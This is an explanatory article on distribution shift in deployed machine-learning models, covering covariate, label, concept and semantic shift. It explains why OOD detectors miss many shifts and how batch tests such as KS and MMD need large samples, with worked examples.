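# Why out-of-distribution detection alone misses real-world distribution shifts

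## What distribution shift is and how deployed systems look for it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. It is a common reason why a model that did well in testing does worse after release. Some operators guard against it with an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how much each input differs from the training data and flags the input if its score exceeds a threshold.

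An out-of-distribution detector catches some changes better than others. Heavy fog makes a road camera's images look odd. But a loan application from a worker in an industry that has just collapsed can look exactly like those the bank approved the year before, even though the applicant is now less likely to repay.

Tests before release cannot anticipate every change of this kind. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that evaluation before release takes place mostly in controlled settings, which cannot account for the conditions of real use. Their report is mainly about generative AI, but they consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning. They list detecting drift (a common word for shift over time) among the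 challenges, and describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still at an early stage.

### Inputs, answers and the joint distribution

Most of the models discussed here learn from pairs of an input X and a correct answer Y, such as a scan and its diagnosis, or a card payment and whether it was fraudulent. Training fits a function to these pairs, and the function then predicts Y for a new X. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of input and answer occurs. Performance in testing is a guide to performance in use only as long as that distribution stays roughly the same.

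Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution, and DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a set of data-checking tools, uses both:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each input is. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is the chance of each answer once the input is known, which a classifier is trained to estimate. P(Y) is how common each answer is, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs look like for a given answer. Any difference in P(X, Y) between training and deployment is distribution shift. The names for particular kinds of shift depend on which factor changed.

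In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. DataEval's example is a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime images and then used in heavy fog. A truck in fog is still a truck, so P(Y|X) has not changed. The model can still make mistakes because it was trained on few foggy images.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) gives the influenza season as an example, because the disease becomes more common but its causes do not change. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose influenza accounts for 10% of a clinic's patients in autumn and 40% in winter, and in both seasons 90% of patients with influenza and 20% of other patients have a fever. The share of all patients with a fever then rises from 27% to 48%. The chance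 that a patient with a fever has influenza rises from one in three to three in four, but a model fitted to the autumn patients would still predict one in three.

Label shift also tends to change the distribution of inputs. In the example, more patients arrive with a fever. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, states more generally that a shift in P(Y) naturally triggers one in P(X). The input distribution stays the same only if the labels that become more common produce the same mix of inputs as the ones they replace.

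Concept shift, often called "concept drift", is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input has a different correct answer or a different risk. For example, when a platform bans a kind of advertisement it used to allow, the right decision about the same text changes. DataEval lists changes in labelling standards and in adversaries' behaviour among the causes. The influenza winter is also a concept shift by this definition, because the same fever now carries a higher risk. The types of shift overlap, and DataEval notes that real events often involve several at once.

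Semantic shift occurs when inputs come from classes the model was never trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs that then has to label an airplane. Both of its possible answers are wrong. This is an extreme change in P(Y), because a class that had probability zero in training now appears.

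### What "out-of-distribution" means

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" in at least two ways. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses it broadly, for any test data whose joint distribution differs from that of the training data. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a detector built from several classifiers, uses it only for inputs from new classes. A familiar class in unfamiliar conditions still counts as in-distribution there, because the classifier should be able to handle it. The foggy truck is therefore out-of-distribution in the broad sense, but a detector that flags it is wrong under the narrower definition.

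The difference affects what a published result covers. A detector with an excellent score on new classes may have been designed not to flag fog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) observes that OOD benchmarks do not specify which type of shift they aim to capture. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, separate four meanings of the term and warn that people may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on out-of-distribution data in general.

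"Semantic shift" also has no settled meaning. Tamang and colleagues use it for any change in P(Y|X), which includes both new classes and new rules for old inputs. These two cases leave different evidence and need different remedies, so they have separate names below. "Semantic shift" refers only to new classes, "concept shift" to a changed answer or risk for a given input, and "out-of-distribution" to a single input that is unlike the training data for any reason.

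### Instruments for finding a shift

Operators have three main instruments, which differ in what they read.

An OOD detector scores one input at a time, for example by its distance from the training examples or by the model's uncertainty. Because the score is available immediately, the system can withhold the model's output or pass the case to a person before anyone acts on the output.

A batch test compares many inputs, or many model outputs, with a reference group. In DataEval, the operator fits the test to reference data, then runs it on each new batch. The test returns a yes-or-no flag and a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups came from the same distribution. Suppose the average age of a hospital's patients rises from 58 to 63. Every one of those patients may be ordinary, so an OOD detector may flag none of them, but a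 batch test on a few hundred could detect the change. A batch test can also miss a few very strange inputs, because they barely change the average of a large batch. DataEval's documentation describes the two methods as complementary, and neither as sufficient alone.

Performance monitoring compares a model's predictions with ground-truth labels, the correct answers for those inputs, and counts how often the model was wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that such methods detect drops in performance directly but depend on labels being available. The other two methods measure changes in the data, so someone still has to infer whether the model's decisions have become worse.

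### Thresholds, false alarms and how researchers grade detectors

An OOD detector produces a number, and somebody has to choose the value at which it raises an alarm. Take 100 familiar inputs from the same source as the training data and 100 unfamiliar ones, and let a higher score mean a stranger input. An invented detector might give these counts:

| Threshold | Familiar inputs flagged (of 100) | Unfamiliar inputs flagged (of 100) |
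|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 35 |
| Medium | 5 | 60 |
| Low | 20 | 80 |
| Very low | 50 | 95 |

A lower threshold catches more of the unfamiliar inputs and costs more false alarms, meaning familiar inputs that the detector flags.

FPR@95 (false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) describes a single point on this scale. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 of the 100 familiar inputs, then counts how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. This is the medium threshold in the table, where the detector flags 60 unfamiliar inputs and accepts 40, so FPR@95 is 40%. A lower FPR@95 is better. The name is a little confusing because a "false positive" here is an unfamiliar input that the detector misses, not a false alarm.

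*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical image benchmarks, also uses the familiar data to set the threshold. Some papers use the anomalies instead. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold so that the detector catches at least 95% of anomalies, then reports the share of clean inputs it flags. By that convention, the detector in the table scores 50% (bottom row). Figures from papers that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

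AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. With 100 inputs of each kind, there are 10,000 pairs. If the unfamiliar input scores higher in 8,800 of them, AUROC is 0.88. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

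Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate the models that detectors are meant to protect. For a diagnostic model, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Such a model usually also has an operating threshold, the score above which the clinic acts, for example by recalling the patient for another scan. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every patient's score rises by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change but the clinic recalls more people.

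Equal groups of 100 make grading easy, but unfamiliar inputs are usually rare in deployment. Faust and colleagues describe Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients at two Mayo Clinic hospitals in Minnesota need palliative care. It was called about 80,000 times a day. If an OOD detector with the medium threshold checked every call, and one call in a thousand was unfamiliar, the detector would catch 48 of the 80 unfamiliar calls each day and raise nearly 4,000 false alarms. About one alarm in 84 would be genuine, even though the detector has an AUROC of 0.88.

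### Why the correct answers come late

Performance monitoring could detect many shifts if ground-truth labels arrived promptly, but in many applications they arrive late, so the weaknesses of other monitoring methods matter more. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a preprint on fraud, credit and clinical models, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. A card issuer learns that a payment was fraudulent when the customer reports it, days or weeks later, and payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model. Clinical outcomes can take months or years. Regulated firms then do their own validation, and the time between spotting a possible problem and confirming it can reach six months or longer.

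Some labels never arrive. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. Of these, 15 reported missing ground truth as a problem, while 8 had an approach that addressed some part of it. According to the review, labels "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". For example, when a bank blocks a payment to prevent fraud, the block also prevents anyone from finding out whether the customer would have disputed it. When doctors treat a patient whom a model has flagged and the patient recovers, the record can look like a false alarm.

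Collecting labels also takes staff time. The Control Tower team meant to build a separate data pipeline to record whether patients received palliative care, but other tasks took priority. Instead, the team monitored the model's predicted probabilities and its 126 input features, comparing the most recent two weeks with the training data. Faust and colleagues acknowledge that this left concept shift unmonitored. They report that the predicted probabilities stayed mostly consistent over two years of use, and they count this in the tool's favour. But the probabilities would also have stayed steady if patients' needs had changed in ways that the 126 features did not record.

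Label-free monitoring, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, is attractive because it can start on the day of release and costs little once the data are flowing. There is less evidence that it works in deployment than its popularity might suggest. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources presented a monitoring approach or tool, with or without labels. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine had tested theirs in live production. Researchers are trying to make label-free methods more selective. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes an algorithm that should raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model worse, with statistical guarantees that hold under certain assumptions.

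What these methods can detect from inputs alone depends on the kind of shift. Solozobov classifies covariate shift as observable without labels, label shift as partly observable, and concept shift as not observable. These categories describe what is possible in principle, so a particular detector or test can still miss an observable shift. Real events also mix the types, as the influenza example did.

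## How detectors score a single input, and where the score goes wrong

Most OOD detectors compute a single score from numbers the classifier has already produced while making its prediction, rather than from the raw input. An operator can therefore add one to a deployed model with little extra computation and no retraining. But the detector can only use what the classifier has learned to represent, and this limit causes many of its failures.

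### From input to score

Take a network that sorts photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks. A photograph enters as a grid of pixel values, and the network's layers convert it into a shorter list of numbers called features. The final layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits f_1 to f_K, for K classes, into probabilities that add up to 1:

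p_k = exp(f_k) / [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. A detector computes a score from the features, the logits or both, and compares it with a threshold.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the predicted class:

MSP(x) = max_k p_k

A low MSP counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The energy score also uses the logits, but keeps information about their overall size that softmax discards. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, define it as:

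E(x) = −log [exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K)]

Here a high value counts as unfamiliar. Three invented photographs show how the two scores can disagree:

| Photograph | Logits (airplane, cat, truck) | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 5, 2 | 0.94 | −5.07 |
| B | −3, 1, −2 | 0.94 | −1.07 |
| C | 2, 2.2, 1.9 | 0.39 | −3.14 |

For photograph A, the exponentials are 2.7, 148.4 and 7.4, which add up to 158.5, so the probability of "cat" is 148.4 / 158.5 = 0.94. Each of B's logits is four lower than A's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so B has the same MSP as A, but its energy is four higher. C is the most unfamiliar of the three by MSP, while B is the most unfamiliar by energy.

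Mahalanobis distance uses the features instead. The detector's designer first runs the training data through the network and records the average feature list μ_c for each class c, along with a covariance matrix S, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new input with features z, the score is the distance to the nearest class average:

D(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

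The matrix S⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the training data varied a lot. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1, an input 3 units from the class average along the first feature gets a distance of 3²/9 = 1, while an input 3 units away along the second gets 3²/1 = 9. This weighting is sensible if unfamiliar inputs differ in directions where familiar ones rarely do, but it causes misses when they differ in other directions.

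Some detectors measure the distance to the nearest training examples instead of to a class average, and hybrids such as ViM (virtual-logit matching) combine features with logits.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors measure the wrong thing. A feature-based score measures how far an input's features lie from those seen in training, and a logit-based score measures how uncertain the model is about which of its known classes to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. These three properties often occur together, which is why detectors work at all, but training a classifier only to separate its own classes from each other does not require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

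In their simplest demonstration, they trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on the three classes above (airplanes, cats and trucks) from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. It reached 95% accuracy. Then they showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Logits can fail in the same way. Another small network they trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

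The problem remains in networks trained on many more classes, although they have more reason to learn rich features than a three-class network does. Li and colleagues also tested 14 models on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with three sets of unfamiliar images. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, MSP accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average. The other logit-based scores, including energy, also averaged over 60%. Better models reduced the error but did not eliminate it. On one of the harder sets, MSP accepted 83% of unfamiliar images with ResNet-18 and 56% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a much larger network trained on internet-scale data.

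Some of these errors come from familiar images that are ambiguous. A photograph of a desk may contain both a keyboard and a cup, and a model is correct to divide its probability between them, but doing so lowers its MSP. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated familiar images with several valid labels from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The opposite error occurs when a model assigns high confidence to an unfamiliar image. The models' confidence on pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes, was similar to their confidence on familiar photographs.

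Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They tested a version of the language model BART trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on that data. They then gave it sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. Detectors using four logit-based scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of these pairs as familiar, while a detector that assigned scores at random would accept 95%. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs in source and style, so an operator might be content for the model to answer without an alarm. QNLI poses a different task, pairing questions with sentences from Wikipedia, and the detectors still accepted 83% to 88% of its pairs.

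A better score could help detect these inputs only if the features contain useful information that the current score doesn't use. To test this, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, learns from the features of unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. They attribute the oracle's remaining errors to information missing from the features. Even with the largest of the 12 models in this experiment, again DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle's error (1 minus AUROC) was over 5%. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong because a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining cases.

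Real detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the task. When Li and colleagues reduced the features of four ImageNet models to the few dimensions that best distinguished a given set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best dimensions for one set made detection worse on others, so an operator cannot choose them in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive.

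### New classes and new conditions

Benchmarks can hide this weakness because their unfamiliar images often come from a different source and differ in style as well as content. A detector may then do well by responding to style. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a test set to separate style from content. They took images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k, so that the familiar and unfamiliar photographs came from the same collection process. They removed classes that overlap with familiar ones (for example, "frozen dessert" contains "ice cream") and spent 20 hours choosing among the rest by hand. The final test set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

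Yang and colleagues compared nine detectors on 13 networks. On an older test set, the best of the newer methods beat MSP by 5.5 points of AUROC, but on ImageNet-OOD no method beat it by even one point. The newer methods were also more sensitive to changes of style. All nine detectors tended to score sketches of familiar classes as stranger than photographs of new classes. When the researchers zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the network still classified it correctly with 98% confidence. ViM scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

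A detector like this could flag many harmless changes and still miss new classes. Yang and colleagues also tried a more practical test, in which the detector should flag any image the network misclassifies, whatever the reason. MSP did better than all the newer methods on this test.

### Robust training can hide a change from the detector

Engineers usually want a model to keep working when lighting, position or camera angle changes. One common method is to train it on altered copies of each image, so that dark and bright images of a truck produce nearly the same features. If the features are exactly the same, every score computed from them is the same too, and the detector cannot detect the change in light. Li and colleagues point out that robustness to covariate shift therefore conflicts directly with detecting it. An alarm about darkness is unnecessary for a model that handles it perfectly,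 but the operator might still want to know that a lamp has failed.

In practice, training removes some variation and leaves the rest, as the ostrich shows. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how the training method affects detection. It compared 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, using 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard model. As more advanced training methods raised accuracy further, detection got slightly worse. The average decline was small, with a rank correlation of −0.08, so it is weak evidence of a general conflict between accuracy and detection. Two recent detectors, SCALE and ReAct, declined clearly, while others barely changed. According to Krumpl and colleagues, techniques that blend or cut together training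 images compress the features, which makes familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. Retraining a classifier to be more accurate may therefore make detection worse, even if the detector stays the same.

The features a classifier has learned to use also affect which anomalies a detector catches. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions and tested detectors on photographs with ink marks, which the training images did not have. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles a lesion, than for black ink. If detection simply became easier as an object looked less like the training data, black ink would have been easier to detect. The researchers recoloured objects in the photographs to check that the colour was responsible, and most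 of the 40 detection methods they studied performed worse when an object's colour differed from that of the region the classifier relied on.

They attribute the effect to the Mahalanobis formula, which gives little weight to directions where the training features already varied a lot. The colour differences lay largely in those directions, and removing them reduced the effect for several feature-based methods. The problem was limited to small objects, because large ones were easy to detect in any colour.

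### Ensembles, density models and outlier exposure

One way to improve on a single classifier's scores is to use an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. The ensemble's total uncertainty is the average uncertainty of the individual models plus the disagreement between them. Disagreement seems the better sign of an unfamiliar input, because training should make the models agree on familiar ones.

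Li and colleagues object that disagreement is still the wrong quantity, because the models disagree about which known class to assign. With more training data, the models come to agree, even on inputs from classes they have never seen. The researchers tested this on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a statistical approximation to represent many possible versions of its final layer. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a single model. Only the final layer varied, whereas models in a full ensemble also differ in their features and may still disagree at larger training set sizes. The experiment therefore supports the argument but doesn't show how much detection worsens in real ensembles.

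Density models avoid classes altogether. They estimate p(x), how likely an input is under the training distribution, and flag unlikely inputs. But the quantity an operator needs is the chance that an input is out-of-distribution, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

A model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because detection also depends on what the unfamiliar inputs look like. Li and colleagues show this with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model that fits the familiar values perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the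 data, gives larger values lower likelihoods and reaches about 0.92.

The same thing happened with real images. As Li and colleagues deliberately degraded a density model of ImageNet features, it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images. They also tested a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, trained on ImageNet. It detected photographs of plants and animals from another source reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

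Density models can also fail to detect noise and blur. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports a mean AUROC of 0.583 for likelihood scores from a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on corrupted versions of similar images. Typicality, a common alternative that measures whether an input falls in the region where most of the training distribution's probability lies, gave 0.455, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

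Outlier exposure takes a different approach and shows the classifier some unfamiliar inputs during training. The classifier learns to predict the right class for familiar inputs and to spread its probability evenly over all K classes for the outliers. Its training loss has two parts:

loss = average CE(f(x), y) over familiar inputs + α × average CE(f(x′), u) over outliers

CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predicted probabilities that differ from the target. The target u gives every class a probability of 1/K, and α sets how much the outliers count. After this training, the classifier should have a low MSP on unfamiliar inputs.

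The method needs training outliers that resemble the ones that turn up later. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that the method greatly improved detection on small-scale datasets, where the training outliers were similar to those in the test. The match was poorer on large-scale datasets. Li and colleagues saw a similar limit when they gave outliers their own class. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as outside its two classes, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

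Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that it improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on ordinary test images. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar classes in changed conditions, such as blurred images. Training a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of strange images also lowers its confidence on a blurred image of a truck.

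Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They report that some leading detection methods lose about 15% of their accuracy under slight noise. For softmax-based detectors, they also prove a lower limit on the classifier's error under covariate shift, which rises as the classifier becomes more appropriately uncertain about new classes. The limit applies meaningfully only when the new classes and the altered familiar images are so similar that the model cannot treat them very differently. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because the hardest new classes look a lot like familiar ones. They also propose a training method that measures uncertainty separately for the two cases, and report that it gives the best detection on standard benchmarks with no loss of accuracy. If that result holds elsewhere, the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods rather than from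 outlier exposure itself, though suitable outliers would still be needed.

### What detectors do well

Detectors are much better at recognising obvious novelty. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, on 15 sets of unfamiliar images. This table shows the FPR@95 of the best detector on five of them:

| Unfamiliar images | Accepted as familiar (FPR@95) |
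|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs | 5.8% |
| NINCO, hand-checked new classes | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures are optimistic for two reasons. The researchers picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results, which an operator cannot do. EVA02-L had also been trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, so those classes were probably not new to it. Li and colleagues saw a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD in other models with the same training history. Even so, the plant results show that a good detector can catch nearly all inputs of some new kinds with few false alarms.

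The last set in the table shows how quickly this changes when the novelty is subtle. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from images that ImageNet's annotators had labelled wrongly, and kept 655 that clearly belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". More than half show something closely related to the labelled class, such as a different breed of the same animal. Because human annotators had already mislabelled these images, the test is deliberately hard, but it is plausible for any system that has to deal with rare variants of common things.

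Part of the experiment used models that match images with text to test whether the difficulty lies in the features. These models can compare a photograph with the names of the familiar classes and with a list of names for possible outliers. The best of them, SigLIP2-g, accepted 71.8% of the unfamiliar images when it had only the familiar names. The figure fell to 51.3% with a list of near relatives of each familiar class, written by a language model, and to 6.0% with the correct names of the outliers. This model's features therefore contained nearly all the information needed, but the detector needed the outliers' names to use it. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' view that detectors cannot pick out the relevant features in advance, but it suggests that overlapping features are a smaller problem for the newest models than for the ones they tested.

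*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows that a faulty benchmark can make a detector look worse than it is. A detector tested on scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The test documents meant to be unfamiliar were memos, but the training data also contained memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

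This kind of error does not seem to explain the failures in general. Balachandran tested 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets for the error and got a positive result on only one, which appears to be hard rather than faulty. Across 19 correctly constructed tests, a linear classifier with labelled examples of both groups reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. In the most extreme case, a set of newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier scored 0.88. As with the image models, the information needed to separate the two groups was present, but the detectors could not find it without labelled examples.

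Detectors designed for language models can do much better than the logit scores that failed with BART. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a detector that combines a language model's internal representations of a text and measures their distance from those of familiar texts. The detector was trained without outliers, and in tests on a summarisation model it had a mean AUROC of 0.964 over four sets of outliers. At the 95% threshold, it accepted about 3% to 4% of the outliers in two of the sets and 28% to 30% in the other two. The task and the outliers differ from those in the BART experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the detector itself.

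Theory gives another reason not to dismiss detection altogether. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify conditions under which a detector trained only on familiar examples can become as accurate as one likes, given enough of them. Knowing that the familiar and unfamiliar distributions never produce the same input is not enough, because any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could come from either distribution.

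Detection becomes possible if every familiar input is at least a known distance τ from every unfamiliar one. The detector can then accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill in the familiar region. If that region is also limited in size, one can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Detection is also possible without a minimum distance if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and one of them is smooth, meaning that its probability density does not change abruptly.

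Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because benchmarks have such favourable properties. A benchmark that pairs ImageNet with outliers from clearly different classes may come close to having a minimum distance, while the mislabelled fish probably does not. The theorems also do not guarantee that a practical number of examples is enough, and filling in a region of high-dimensional data, such as images, can take an enormous number.

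Both conditions require that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, so they don't help with loan applications that look the same as last year's but now carry more risk.

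## How batch tests find drift, and what is too small, slow or local for them

A batch test can detect a change even when each input looks familiar on its own, but it needs enough inputs to distinguish the change from chance. Small, local or gradual changes can require more inputs than a system receives in months.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compared methods of detecting shift and found a shift between the predefined training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, though researchers usually treat the two sets as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The difference is barely visible, yet a test on all the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

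### How pooling reveals a small change

Suppose an input feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its mean then moves to 0.1. An OOD detector that flags values above 1.645 will flag about 50 of every 1,000 inputs before the change and about 61 after it, with nothing to distinguish the extra 11 from the rest.

The average of a batch varies much less than a single value. For n inputs its standard deviation is 1/√n, which is about 0.04 for 620 inputs. A test with a 5% false alarm rate therefore raises an alarm when the batch average exceeds 1.645 × 0.04, or about 0.066. If the true mean is 0.1, about 80% of batches exceed that level. This chance of detecting a real change is the test's power. The general formula for the number of inputs is:

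n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / d²

Here d is the size of the shift in standard deviations, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power. Because d is squared, detecting a shift half as large requires four times as many inputs.

The figure of 620 applies when the operator knows the reference mean exactly and tests only for an increase. Testing for a change in either direction takes about 785 inputs. If the operator has to estimate the reference mean from a sample of the same size, the one-sided test needs about 1,240 inputs in each group. Counting the OOD detector's flags would also work as a batch test, but it discards most of the information in the values and needs about 2,500 inputs.

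### From raw inputs to an alarm

Real inputs have many features, and a distribution can change shape while its mean stays the same, so a practical batch test takes more steps than comparing means. The operator first chooses a reference window, such as the training data or the first month after release, and a window of recent data to compare with it.

If the inputs are images or text, the next step is to reduce each one to a shorter list of numbers. Rabanser and colleagues tried several methods, including principal components analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress an input. They also used the softmax outputs of the classifier that the test is meant to protect, which require almost no extra computation because the classifier has already produced them.

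Any such reduction maps some different inputs to the same numbers, so a shift can disappear at this step. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are trivial to construct, but suspect they rarely occur unless someone is trying to hide the shift. The choice of reduction still matters in ordinary use. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the same data can give different test results depending on how the inputs are represented.

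The operator then applies a two-sample test, which asks whether two groups could plausibly come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this for one feature at a time. For each value v, it compares the share of reference inputs at or below v with the same share of recent inputs, and takes the largest gap:

D = max_v |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

If half of a hospital's reference patients are 58 or younger but only 36% of recent patients are, the gap at age 58 is 14 percentage points. For the feature whose mean moved by 0.1 standard deviations, the largest gap is only four points.

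Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. Formally, it is the distance between the two groups' average positions after a function called a kernel has mapped the inputs into another space. In practice, a program estimates its square from the similarity k(a, b) of pairs of inputs:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different reference inputs, and y and y′ are different recent inputs. A common kernel is exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart, and σ controls how quickly it falls. If both groups come from the same distribution, inputs are about as similar across the groups as within them, and the estimate is close to zero.

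Suppose the reference values are 0 and 1, the recent values are 3 and 4, and σ = 1. The similarity within each group is 0.368, and the average similarity across the groups is 0.005, so MMD² is 0.368 + 0.368 − 0.009, or about 0.73. A permutation test turns this into a p-value by regrouping the inputs and repeating the calculation. The four values can be split into two pairs in only two other ways, which give −0.38 and −0.35. The actual grouping gives the highest of the three values, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3. With hundreds of inputs, the program tries many random regroupings, and the p-value is roughly the share that give an MMD² at least as large as the actual one.

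The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) permutation test is slow for large groups because it compares inputs in pairs. According to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), its running time grows with the square of the number of inputs, so ten times as many inputs take about 100 times as long. The paper proposes splitting the data into smaller batches to save time, but in its experiments with 5,000 inputs, MMD missed fewer changes in the mean when the batches were few and large.

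The last step is to set the alarm level α, often 5%. With K separate KS tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher than α. The Bonferroni correction corrects for this by raising an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K.

### How many images the tests need

Rabanser and colleagues tested these combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that they had altered in various ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The best combination overall was the simple one of softmax outputs, separate KS tests and the Bonferroni correction. This table shows how often it detected a shift, averaged over different kinds of alteration:

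| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
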